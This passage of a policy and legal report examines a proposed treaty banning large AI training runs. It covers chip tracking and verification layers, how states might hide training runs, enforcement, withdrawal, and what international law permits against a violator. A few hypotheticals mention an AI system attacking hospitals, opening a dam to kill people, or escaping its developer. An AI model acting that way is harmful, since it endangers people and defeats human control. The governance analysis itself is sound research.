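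Chips could also help show where they are. A chip would reply to signals from servers around the world, and since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within ten milliseconds of the server's signal must come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. The chip would sign each reply with a secret key stored inside it, but if someone extracted the key, another computer could answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart estimated that building chips secure enough to resist the most capable governments would take at least two years. A tamper-proof device beside each existing chip might take one or two years to develop and another year to produce and fit.

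### Checking what the chips do

Knowing where the chips are does not show what their owners use them for. Baker and colleagues break the problem into four checks:

- The owner has described its use of the chips accurately.
- That use is allowed.
- Nothing else is running at the declared sites.
- There are no large undeclared sites.

A government that wanted to cheat would exploit the weakest of the four checks, so strengthening the other three would do little to catch it. Baker and colleagues therefore propose six largely independent "layers", each of which could in principle cover all four.

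| Layer | How it works | New technology needed? | Estimated time to readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep signed records of their work | Yes | At least two years |
| Network taps | Devices record samples of the data passing between chips | Yes | Up to two years to design and test one version, then about a year to fit it |
| Physical sensors | Power use and other measurements are compared with the declared work | Yes | Uncertain, because researchers have not solved some of the basic problems |
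| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | No | Soon after an agreement |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | No | Soon after an agreement |
| National intelligence | Governments gather evidence themselves | No | Already in use |

The time estimates for the first two layers come from Scher and Thiergart (2024). A year later, the MIRI treaty's drafters had seen little progress on secure chips and thought ideal versions of them were still two to five years away. As a crude stopgap, Article VII requires owners to switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify. A treaty signed today would therefore begin with foreign inspectors stationed in data centres, or with many idle chips.

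Security features built into the chips would give the clearest view, because the chip itself records what it does. But the inspected state owns the chips and may also have made them, and the industry's security record is mixed. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered during 2024 in its own protective technologies and AMD's. If existing chips proved too insecure, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

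Taps and sensors avoid part of this problem because specialists from both sides can examine them before installation, but they provide less precise information. Inspectors would use them to confirm what most of the chips were doing and show that too little chip time was left over for a banned run. To check a declared job, inspectors could rerun a random part of it and see whether the result matched.

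Small errors in this bookkeeping could hide a training run that exceeds the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours to account for in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm 95 per cent of them, 360,000 remain unexplained, enough for about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. At that rate, a hidden run could pass the limit in 46 days. At a site ten times as large, it would take less than five days.

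Limiting the connections between chips would help, because chips exchange far more data in training than when running a finished model. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Each group could still run finished models for users, but combining groups for a large training run would be difficult. A single group could still reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about six months, so inspectors would need another check for runs of that size.

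Some of the runs that MIRI wants to ban would be too small for several of the RAND layers to detect reliably. Baker and colleagues designed their system for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Even 2,000 chips running for two months perform about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times as much as MIRI would allow.

China objects to verification that exposes model weights and training methods, and American companies would probably not welcome it either. Baker and colleagues propose small "trusted clusters" to avoid this exposure. The inspecting side would supply and guard the computers so that nobody could rig the test. The inspected side would control the building that houses them and let out only a short answer, such as whether a model complied. Britain's AI Security Institute has run a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic, using protective features in existing chips.

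Verification equipment could become a tool for spying or sabotage. Both sides would need to agree on one simple design, take random samples apart and restrict what the devices could transmit. If a device could also switch chips off, Baker and colleagues propose that several parties approve each shutdown.

### Insiders and inspectors

The three layers that need no new technology depend on people. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 to its Gemini models. If each of 287 people independently had a 1 per cent chance of revealing a violation, there would be about a 94 per cent chance that at least one would reveal it. For a team of 30, the chance falls to 26 per cent. But a government that meant to cheat would choose loyal people and watch them closely. Baker and colleagues also warn that AI may soon do much of the engineers' work, which would leave fewer people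 who could report a violation.

Under Article X of the MIRI draft, governments would have to protect whistleblowers from retaliation, offer them and their families asylum, and void confidentiality agreements that silence them. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. The drafters estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to keep track of. The researcher's own government could send an official to an interview to prevent misconduct, but few researchers would accuse their government in front of that official.

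Better lie detectors would make interviews more useful, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them because governments could abuse them. Intelligence agencies can work without the suspected state's cooperation. The treaty would require each party not to interfere with the others' satellites and other means of observation. Smaller countries would mostly rely on what the United States and China found out about each other.

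In a challenge inspection, the suspected state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, compared with up to five days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. But the Executive Council would first have to approve the inspection by consensus. Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, the draft does not bar the suspected state from voting, so China or the United States could block an inspection on its own territory.

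The chemical weapons rule would not work on a Council with only two members, because the accuser would decide alone. The treaty could instead let each power demand a fixed number of inspections a year without a vote. The draft already caps inspections at 20 a year in each country, which would limit harassment.

### What a halt would cost

The treaty would give governments a register of computing sites, oversight of training runs and a list of scientists to watch. Scher and his co-authors accept that a government could abuse these powers, but they expect the present course to be worse. They think a private company would probably build the first superintelligence, and if it could control the system, perhaps one to ten people would hold more power than anyone in history. They point out that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear research. As safeguards against abuse,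 they suggest narrow legal powers and shared control.

This reply is convincing only to people who think superintelligence is close. Anyone who expects it to take many decades would be accepting surveillance now to prevent a danger that may never arise. The safeguards would also be weakest in countries without independent courts, where abuse is most likely.

A halt would also mean giving up the discoveries that more capable general models might bring, though people could keep using existing models and developers could train specialised ones. Some critics would prefer a short pause in which AI systems work out how to make superintelligence safe. The drafters reply that a system too weak to be dangerous may be too weak to solve the problem, and that a stronger one may not be trustworthy. They concede that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but doubt it would be enough. Among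 other things, they would want to see safety researchers solve such problems for years before lifting the ban.

The drafters admit that their treaty could also leak secrets. It would forbid inspectors from taking data out of a training site, and military data centres could have fewer foreign visitors and more automatic checks. But the Technical Body would have to pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to the United States and China. A French or Japanese company would have to show its training code to an organisation that reports to the governments of its largest competitors. The version on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website protected members better, because its agency would have kept the details of declared runs to itself unless it found a violation.

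Progress since 2025 has made the draft's focus on new training out of date. The draft let existing models run because it assumed that the models of August 2025 could do little to advance superintelligence. It warned that once AI could automate much of AI research, a treaty would also have to control how people used finished models, which would require more invasive checks. By the autumn of 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic was already pointing to AI that speeds up AI research.

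If governments signed the same text today, companies could keep using models far more capable than those the drafters had in mind. Article VIII would ban certain research even when an AI system did it, but inspectors would have to distinguish a model fixing ordinary software from one inventing a better training method. The Technical Body could lower the training limits, as the drafters intended, but this would not affect models that companies had already trained. The drafters wanted governments to act early because they expected delay to make verification harder and perhaps impossible.

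### Two other drafts

In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a treaty built around a global cap on computing, which would ban AI systems trained with more than an agreed amount. The treaty would also protect whistleblowers, set up communication channels and require governments to prepare emergency plans. Enforcement would depend on a new international agency, which governments would still have to negotiate. The cap is the easiest of these rules to state and check, but at the rate of progress that MIRI assumes, a fixed cap would become three times weaker every year.

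Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a conditional treaty in March 2025. Developers could exceed a computing threshold if they accepted audits of their models, security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee developers and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. Companies and governments would find this easier to accept than a ban, because work would stop only if there was evidence of danger.

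The conditional treaty depends on auditors recognising a dangerous model in time. Scher and Thiergart think the science of testing models is too immature to establish many of the properties that matter. The MIRI draft avoids relying on such tests by banning large runs altogether, which would also prevent many harmless models from being trained. A government should prefer the conditional treaty if it trusts the tests. Otherwise, it would have to decide how much harmless work to give up.

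### Getting there in stages

Scher and his co-authors do not expect governments to accept all this at once. In an appendix, they sketch a hypothetical path in six stages:

1. The United States and China issue a joint declaration, which includes a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They begin to track chips.
2. They set up secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential information on their most important systems each year and announce large training runs in advance.
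3. They negotiate limits and test ways to verify them.
4. The treaty takes effect.
5. Researchers and governments use the time to work on making superintelligence safe and on problems such as unemployment and the concentration of power.
6. The world builds superintelligence safely.

The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 belongs in the second stage. Later stages are much harder because limits require each side to give something up. MIRI expects the necessary political will to come from an alarming accident, public pressure or better understanding among policymakers. It also notes that many policies lacked support until shortly before governments adopted them.

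### From a complaint to an attack

A party that suspected another of breaking the treaty would start by asking for an explanation. The other party would have to acknowledge the request within 36 hours and answer it within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the complaint would go to the Executive Council. The Council could order closer monitoring, make the violator give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls "protective actions".

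These procedures could work against most countries, but they would probably fail against the United States and China, the two that matter most. The Council takes its main decisions by consensus, and the text does not exclude an accused country from those decisions. If a finding of violation falls under this rule, as seems likely, neither the United States nor China could be found in breach without its own agreement, which would give each a veto like the one it has in the UN Security Council.

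Article XII would let any party take protective action by itself, without going through the Council, if it had "credible evidence" that someone was trying to build superintelligence. The party could sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb a data centre, whether or not the suspected state had joined the treaty. Unauthorised training above the limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, so even a run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP could in principle expose a country to attack.

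The article allows such attacks only if they are necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, the attacker must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It must publicly explain its purpose, name its targets and state when it will stop, and it may not annex territory or overthrow a government. The other parties promise not to retaliate against an attack that meets these conditions, and the Council reviews each attack afterwards.

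Arms control treaties usually don't state threats of this kind. The drafters prefer to state them because a clear threat deters better and a written rule can limit the use of force. The threat also fits the hardest case in the cheating model, where no later penalty is enough to deter cheating. The precedents they cite include the Stuxnet software that damaged Iranian centrifuges and the bombing of Iran in June 2025.

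Unlike Iran, China could strike back at the American mainland with nuclear weapons, and the United States could do the same to China. A promise not to retaliate would offer little assurance once one of them had bombed the other's data centres, especially since the attacker alone would have judged the evidence. Between the two founding members, a threat to attack is therefore believable only if one side fears superintelligence more than nuclear war. It is more believable against a smaller country, if both powers agree that there is something to stop. Whether international law allows any such attack is a separate question.

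### Leaving the treaty

The treaty would have no end date. As under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a party could withdraw if extraordinary events endangered its supreme interests, but it would have to give 12 months' notice instead of three. During that year, it would have to hand over or disable all its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After leaving, it would still be subject to protective action. These terms respond to the case of North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty with everything it needed to build a bomb.

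A government that wanted to race for superintelligence would be more likely to announce its withdrawal and keep its chips than to willingly surrender them first. The other parties would again have to choose between sanctions and force. The loss of supplies would eventually matter to countries without their own chip factories, because AI chips last only a few years. The United States and China could hold out longer.

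The drafters mention stronger options that they left out of the text. Chips could require a licence that several countries must regularly renew, or governments could place important data centres in third countries that would seize them if the owner withdrew. The two powers could also install switches in each other's data centres that would permanently disable the chips. Either country could then shut down much of the other's AI industry at any time, including during a dispute over something else.

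## What the law allows when a state breaks an AI treaty

Suppose the United States, China and most other countries have joined a treaty with the limits in the MIRI draft, under which training runs above 10²² FLOP need approval and runs above 10²⁴ FLOP are illegal. The treaty provides for inspectors but sets no penalties, so its members have to fall back on general international law. In one of the two leading powers, a company secretly starts a run of 10²⁵ FLOP on 10,000 chips. If each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the run takes

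10²⁵ ÷ (10⁴ × 5 × 10¹⁴) = 2 million seconds, or about 23 days

The run passes the approval threshold after 33 minutes and the ban threshold after 2.3 days. On Day 5, when the run is about a fifth complete, an employee tips off the other leading power. The table shows how soon each legal remedy could take effect.

| Remedy | Time needed after the tip | Earliest day |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent countermeasures, such as freezing assets | Hours | Day 5 |
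| Emergency order from the International Court of Justice, if both states accept its jurisdiction | From a day to a month or more | Day 6 |
| Security Council sanctions, if nobody vetoes them | Four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990 | Day 9 |
| An answer to a request for an explanation | Five days in the MIRI draft, ten in the Chemical Weapons Convention | Day 10 or 15 |
| Ordinary countermeasures | Perhaps a week, for a demand, a notice and an offer of talks | Day 12 |
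| Suspension of the treaty | Three months' notice, unless the case is especially urgent | Day 95 |
| Withdrawal from the treaty | Three months in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, twelve in the MIRI draft | Day 95 or 370 |
| Final judgment from the Court | Usually years | Long after the run |

### Whether the state is responsible for the company

The general rules on breaches are in the *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), which the International Law Commission drafted over several decades. They are not a treaty, and the UN General Assembly only took note of them and commended them to governments (Tams, 2002). But courts treat many of them as customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they believe the law requires it.

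If an army laboratory had started the run, the state would be responsible even if the staff had exceeded their orders. A private company's conduct normally counts as the state's only if the company was exercising governmental powers, or if the state instructed, directed or controlled the conduct. Funding alone does not make the state responsible. In 1986 the International Court of Justice declined to hold the United States responsible for all the abuses committed by the Nicaraguan rebels it had armed and financed, because the United States did not have effective control of the operations. A government that subsidised an AI laboratory and bought its models could use the same defence.

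A government can lose this defence by endorsing what the company did. After Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders approved the occupation, and the Court held that it had become an act of the state. A government that took over the secret model, or publicly endorsed it, would risk a similar finding.

The other power has an easier argument if the treaty obliges each party to prevent banned runs, because the government may then be in breach through its own failure to act. Courts usually interpret a duty to prevent as a duty to make a reasonable effort, so a government with a licensing law and competent inspectors might be blameless if the company had deceived them. It could no longer plead ignorance once the other power had told it where the data centre was. An early warning therefore strengthens the other power's case, but it also gives the company time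 to destroy evidence.

### Deciding whether there is a breach

The other power asks for an explanation on Day 5. On Day 10 the government replies that the chips are running a weather model. By then the run has performed 4.3 × 10²⁴ operations, more than four times the limit.

Inspectors could check whether a state had broken the treaty if its government let them in. If it did not, no outside body would automatically have the authority to decide, so each party would have to judge for itself. A court might accept indirect evidence. When British warships hit mines in Albanian waters in 1946, Britain could not investigate on Albanian territory, so the International Court of Justice allowed it to rely on inferences from the known facts. The Court found Albania responsible in 1949, and Albania paid the compensation in 1996.

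A state that acts on its own judgement that a treaty has been broken takes a risk, because an honest mistake is no excuse. The International Law Commission (2001) explains in its commentary that the test is objective. If the chips really were running a weather model, a state that had frozen the company's assets might itself have broken the law and owe compensation. This should discourage governments from acting on poor intelligence, but it will also make them hesitate when the intelligence is good and too secret to publish.

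### Suspending the treaty

The United Nations' Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets parties suspend or end a treaty after a "material breach". Article 60 defines this as repudiating the treaty without legal grounds or violating a provision essential to its object or purpose. A secret training run at ten times the treaty's limit would qualify, but registering a small cluster a week late probably would not.

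When a state breaks a treaty with many members, the other parties can suspend or end the treaty by unanimous agreement. A party specially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any innocent party can suspend the treaty for itself if the breach radically changes every party's position. Disarmament treaties are the usual example of this last rule, because each member gives up its weapons on the understanding that the others do too. A ban on superintelligence would work the same way.

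Article 65 requires a party to announce what it intends to do and, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months for objections. A 23-day run looks urgent enough to justify a shorter wait. If the accused state objects, the two sides must seek a peaceful settlement. It is unclear how far this procedure would bind the United States, which signed the Convention in 1970 but never ratified it. American officials accept many of its provisions as customary law, and the Court has treated much of Article 60 the same way, but the notice period has weaker support as custom.

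Governments can take much longer than the law requires. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of breaking the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but did not suspend its own obligations until 2019.

The bigger problem is that suspending the limits on training frees the accuser to start a banned run of its own, giving the world two dangerous projects instead of one. That defeats the purpose of the treaty, even though it may be fair to the accuser. Article 60 also allows partial suspension, so the other members could keep the limits and suspend the violator's benefits, such as licensed chips or access to approved models, if negotiators had written those benefits into the treaty.

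### Countermeasures and their limits

Much of what governments would want to do needs no special legal justification. The International Law Commission's commentary distinguishes countermeasures from "retorsion", which is unfriendly conduct that breaks no obligation. A government may recall its ambassador or cancel voluntary aid without proving a breach. It may also stop selling chips if no agreement obliges it to allow the sales.

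However, World Trade Organization (WTO) rules restrict many export bans, so a chip embargo might need the national security exception. The scope of that exception is contested. When Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, European countries banned Argentine imports, and other governments disputed whether trade law allowed the ban.

If an embargo would otherwise be illegal, a state could try to justify it as a countermeasure. Articles 22 and 49 to 54 set these conditions:

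- The target must actually have committed a wrongful act. A state may not aim the measure at anyone else.
- The purpose must be to make the target stop and repair the harm.
- The measure must be temporary and, as far as possible, reversible.
- It must be commensurate with the injury, taking into account the gravity of the breach and the rights at stake.
- It may not involve the threat or use of force, violate fundamental human rights or infringe the protection of diplomats and their premises.
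- The state must first demand compliance, announce its decision and offer to negotiate, but it may take urgent measures to preserve its rights without that notice.

Two cases show how judges assess proportionality. In the 1970s France stopped the American airline Pan Am from switching to a smaller aircraft in London on its way from the American west coast to Paris. The United States responded by deciding to suspend Air France's flights to Los Angeles, which the Commission's commentary describes as economically rather harsher than the French measure. The arbitrators had too little evidence to measure proportionality exactly, but they found the American response not clearly disproportionate, partly because an important principle of American aviation policy was at stake. In the second case, Czechoslovakia diverted most of the Danube into a canal on its own territory after Hungary abandoned a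 joint dam project on the river. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1997 that this was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the water.

A state responding to a secret training run could cite the airline case to argue that the seriousness of the breach justifies a strong response, even if the run has not yet cost anyone any money. The Danube case counts against measures with lasting effects, such as permanently disabling the violator's chip factories.

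A state could also try to stop the run by hacking the data centre. Locking the operators out for a month might be a lawful countermeasure, since it is reversible and destroys nothing. Overheating the chips until they burn out would look more like a use of force. Lawyers have not agreed on exactly which cyber operations count as a use of force.

The rule on urgent measures suits AI well. The Commission notes in its commentary that advance notice might defeat the purpose of countermeasures, because the state facing them can quickly withdraw its money from foreign banks. A company could move its model and computing work to another country even faster.

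The ban on using countermeasures as punishment causes more trouble. Iklé thought that only punitive measures would deter cheating, but countermeasures must end as soon as the violator stops and makes reparation. In the cheating model, this means a government loses little by being caught, so it may conclude that it can try a secret run and stop when someone notices.

A cheating government could also exploit Article 52, which requires countermeasures to cease if the wrongful act has stopped and the dispute is before a court that can bind both sides. The government could let the run continue until Day 20, pause it, save the nearly finished model and agree to go to court. The other states would then have to lift their countermeasures and ask the judges for emergency orders. They could resume their countermeasures only if the government failed to follow the court procedure in good faith.

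### Who else may act

Only an "injured" state has a clear right to take countermeasures. Under Article 42, every party counts as injured if a breach radically changes all the other parties' positions, so a ban on dangerous training would probably let each member respond. But if a government broke a duty to report incidents by failing to warn Brazil about an AI system that was attacking Brazilian hospitals, Brazil would be injured, but Canada might not be.

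Canada could still demand that the government stop and compensate Brazil, if the treaty protected a collective interest of its members. It is less clear whether Canada could also take countermeasures. The International Law Commission reviewed state practice in 2001 and found it limited. In 1998, for example, Britain cut air links with Yugoslavia over the crisis in Kosovo without giving the year's notice its aviation agreement required. The British government said that President Slobodan Milošević had forfeited the right to notice "on moral and political grounds", which is a weak legal justification. The Commission left the question to the future development of the law.

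After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western countries went further and froze roughly $300 billion of Russian central bank reserves, although Russia had not attacked them. Supporters of collective countermeasures treat this as an important precedent, but other lawyers doubt that a practice followed mainly by Western governments is general enough to make law.

### After the run has finished

On Day 23 the run ends and the company has its model. The violating state must still make full reparation for any injury, which means first restoring the situation that existed before the breach, if possible. The most natural remedy would be to delete the model's weights. Other states could lawfully continue their countermeasures until the violating state did so.

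But nobody could be sure that the company had deleted every copy, and its engineers would remember what they had learned. Compensation is a poor substitute because it covers damage with a financial value, such as damage to a ship, and the other states may not have lost anything measurable.

### The Court and the Security Council

The International Court of Justice cannot hear a case unless both states have consented. They can consent by agreeing to submit a particular dispute, joining a treaty that gives the Court jurisdiction, or accepting its jurisdiction in advance through a general declaration. Of the five permanent members of the Security Council, only Britain has such a declaration in force. In 2017 even Britain excluded disputes over nuclear disarmament unless the other four recognised nuclear powers had also consented.

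The United States withdrew its declaration in the 1980s during the case over Nicaragua. The Court later ruled that American support for the rebels had broken international law, and the United States vetoed a Council resolution calling on it to comply.

If both states had accepted its jurisdiction, the International Court of Justice could act quickly. On 2 March 1999, Germany asked it to stop Arizona from executing Walter LaGrand, a German citizen. American authorities had told him far too late of his right to consular help. The Court issued an emergency order the next day, but Arizona executed him that evening. In 2001 the Court ruled that such orders are binding. It could therefore order a government to switch off 10,000 chips while a case continued, but it would have no means of carrying out the order itself.

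If the Security Council decided that the run threatened international peace, it could impose sanctions, which would bind even countries outside the AI treaty. But the power in this example could veto any penalty, because a state involved in a dispute must abstain only when the Council votes on recommendations for settling it peacefully, not when it votes on sanctions or force.

The result might be different if the company were in a country without a veto or a powerful ally. The United States and China would both want to stop a third country from overtaking them, and their agreement would remove the most likely vetoes. After a veto, the UN General Assembly can debate the matter and recommend sanctions but cannot require them.

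### Leaving before the penalty

A government that expected a finding against it might withdraw from the treaty. If the treaty has a withdrawal clause, the government must follow it. If there is no clause, then by default under the Vienna Convention a state may not withdraw without the other parties' consent, unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A state relying on either exception must give at least twelve months' notice.

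The limits continue to apply during the notice period, and a state that leaves remains responsible for any earlier breach. But three months' notice is almost four times as long as the training run, and a state willing to train secretly before giving notice may be willing to do so during the notice period. Notice periods can also cause disputes. When North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it claimed that only one day remained of the notice period from its suspended 1993 withdrawal. Other governments never agreed on whether or when it had legally left.

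### When a state may use force

The law on the use of force is separate from the law on treaty breaches. The UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against another state, with two recognised exceptions. The Security Council may authorise force, and a state may defend itself "if an armed attack occurs", alone or with states it asks for help. Even a serious breach of a treaty is not an armed attack, so it does not trigger the right of self-defence.

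Governments disagree about whether a state must be attacked before it may use force in self-defence. Many, including much of the Non-Aligned Movement of developing countries, read the Charter strictly and say it must. Others allow a state to act against an imminent attack. They often cite a standard that the American secretary of state Daniel Webster set out after British forces destroyed the steamer *Caroline* in American waters in 1837. Webster accepted self-defence only when the need was immediate and overwhelming and left no time to deliberate.

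Under a broader interpretation, which the United States and Britain have supported in different forms, it also matters how likely and how serious the attack is, and whether the victim will have another chance to stop it. Supporters argue that because of missiles and terrorism, a state that waits until Webster's test is met could act too late. Critics reply that almost any government can persuade itself that its last chance has come.

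On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad that was not yet operating. Israel claimed self-defence, saying that Iraq intended to build nuclear bombs to use against it and that attacking the reactor once it was running would have spread radioactive material. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the raid in Resolution 487 as a clear violation of the UN Charter and said that Iraq was entitled to redress, but it imposed no sanctions.

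The members had different reasons. Britain's representative said there had been no instant or overwhelming need for self-defence. Jeane Kirkpatrick, the American representative, said her government's judgement rested solely on Israel's failure to exhaust peaceful means. The American position left open the possibility that a state could lawfully attack such a site once it had exhausted those means.

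### Whether a training run could justify an attack

An attack on a data centre would face the same legal difficulty as the raid on Osirak, because training a model does not physically harm another country and the finished model might never be used against anyone. The case for attacking the hypothetical training run is especially weak. Developers had already trained models of this size by 2025 without causing a catastrophe, though with better methods the same amount of computing would produce a more capable model today.

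Those who would allow an attack in an extreme case argue that a state may strike when it has its last chance to stop the threat. If a training run might produce a system that could disable every rival's defences, a state that waited for the system to attack would have lost the ability to respond. The argument would be much stronger with evidence of a plan, such as orders to use the finished system against another country's nuclear forces. Without such evidence, the attacker would be responding to a capability, as Israel did when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. An attack to prevent an accident would be even harder to justify legally, since a government that carelessly lets a system escape may endanger everyone without intending an attack.

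According to an article in Just Security, the International Court of Justice has applied the ban on force to weapons of every kind, so the technology used makes no legal difference. If a state used an AI system to open a dam and kill thousands of people, the victim state could treat this as an armed attack. The article does not classify AI itself as a weapon, which also makes it hard to treat training as the start of an attack.

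A state might instead plead necessity, which excuses an otherwise unlawful act if it is the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. The act must not seriously damage an essential interest of the target or of the international community. Necessity might excuse secretly cutting off a data centre's network connection, but it cannot excuse breaching a peremptory norm, a rule from which no state may depart. Most lawyers consider the ban on aggression one of these norms.

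The MIRI draft tries to avoid the problem by having its parties agree in advance to tolerate attacks as a last resort. Consent can make foreign military action lawful, as when a government invites another country's troops in. Lawyers disagree about whether consent given years earlier still counts if the government objects at the time of the attack. Article 103 of the Charter also gives a state's Charter duties priority over its duties under any other treaty, so a clause in an AI treaty could not by itself override the ban on force.

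### Countries that never joined

If the company moved to a country outside the treaty, its run would not breach the treaty, so the members would have no right to suspend anything or take countermeasures. They could still use retorsion, such as refusing to sell chips or let engineers travel, as long as they broke no promises to that country.

One proposal would organise such refusals in advance. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests a Secure Chips Agreement that would build on existing export controls to limit the spread of advanced chips. The agreement would support an International AI Agency, which would harmonise and monitor countries' domestic rules.

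The members can also argue from customary law, under which a state may not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights and must take reasonable care to prevent serious harm across its borders. A government that ignored clear evidence of a dangerous AI system could violate these duties even if it had signed no treaty. But the duties developed from cases about naval mines, smoke and polluted rivers, and they set no limit on training. The members would have to prove that a particular training run created a serious risk, which they would not need to do under a treaty with a fixed threshold.

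The Security Council could require every UN member to prevent certain training runs. In 2004 it ordered all states to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of terrorists and other private groups. Some governments objected that the Council's fifteen members were legislating for the whole world, and they would probably object again.

### What lawyers have proposed

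In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) argue that technology leaders' warnings about the dangers of AI call for urgent international legal efforts to regulate it. Harold Koh was the US State Department's chief lawyer under President Barack Obama.

In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, law professors Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In a companion article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), they argue that governments can constrain how companies develop and release such systems in ways that others can verify, report and independently audit. If both arguments are right, a treaty between the two countries mainly needs to reassure each side that the other is complying, and penalties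 matter less.

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) thinks that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. Since there would be no treaty to break yet, the threat could not count as a countermeasure, and the United States could lawfully carry it out only where trade rules already allowed it.

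### The clauses a treaty would need

Article 55 lets a treaty replace the general rules on breaches with its own. Negotiators could therefore close many of these gaps in advance, though governments would have to give something up to close each one.

The treaty should define what counts as evidence. It could treat a government as in breach if it keeps inspectors out for more than 24 hours, or if a large site's records are missing and the operator cannot account for the chips' work. The accuser would then not have to prove what was in a model it had never seen. Governments would lose the benefit of the doubt, and they would have to expose some military sites or be presumed in breach. An honest operator whose recording equipment failed might also have to prove its innocence.

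A body that excludes the accused state would have to decide whether there had been a breach. In a treaty dominated by two powers, it could resemble the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, set up in 1981 after the embassy hostage crisis. Each side appoints three of the nine members, and the other three are from third countries. The tribunal has dealt with thousands of claims, most of them by private claimants against one of the governments, even though the two countries had broken off diplomatic relations. To accept such a body, the United States and China would have to let outsiders rule on their national security, which neither allows the International Court of Justice to do. The treaty should also name replacement judges in advance. The WTO's appeals body stopped functioning in December 2019 because the United States had blocked new appointments.

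Deadlines would have to be short enough to stop a run before it finishes. After a tip on Day 5, the treaty could require the operator to preserve its records within hours and admit inspectors on Day 6. The tribunal could issue a provisional order on Day 7 to switch off the chips, when the run would be about 30 per cent complete, and leave the final ruling for later. Governments would have less time to check facts and consult their capitals, so mistakes would be more common, but they need not be very expensive. If renting a chip costs $2 an hour, keeping 10,000 of them idle for two weeks costs about $6.7 million, and the treaty could set up a fund to compensate innocent owners.

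Penalties should take effect without a new political decision. The treaty could list them by severity, starting with the loss of chip supplies, and require them to continue for a fixed period after the violation ends. That would make them punitive, which the law does not allow countermeasures to be. Members would also have to promise not to challenge the penalties under trade law. The agreements behind the Iran–United States tribunal put $1 billion of Iran's frozen money into an account to pay successful American claimants. Each AI power could likewise deposit assets abroad that it would lose after a breach. Governments could no longer excuse a useful ally, and would have to hurt their own exporters whenever the treaty required it. No deposit is likely to match the value that a government might place on winning a race to superintelligence, so early detection would still matter more.

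An AI treaty could limit withdrawal as the International Criminal Court does. A state must give a year's notice before leaving the Court, and its departure does not end matters the Court was already considering. The Philippines left in 2019, but its authorities arrested former president Rodrigo Duterte in 2025 on a warrant from a case that grew out of an inquiry begun before the withdrawal. An AI treaty could similarly keep inspectors' rights and penalties in force until any open investigation had ended. Governments would give up the quick exit they have usually insisted on in arms control, and the US Senate might find this the hardest clause to accept.

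Finally, each government would have to bring its companies under the treaty by law. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to make banned activities a crime, including when their citizens commit them abroad. A similar rule would cover engineers who moved to a country outside the AI treaty. Negotiators could also borrow a rule from the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which makes states internationally responsible for their private companies' activities in space and requires them to supervise those companies. A government would then be responsible even if a laboratory had acted alone or hidden its activities, so it would need the power to enter companies' data centres, read their records and stop their work.
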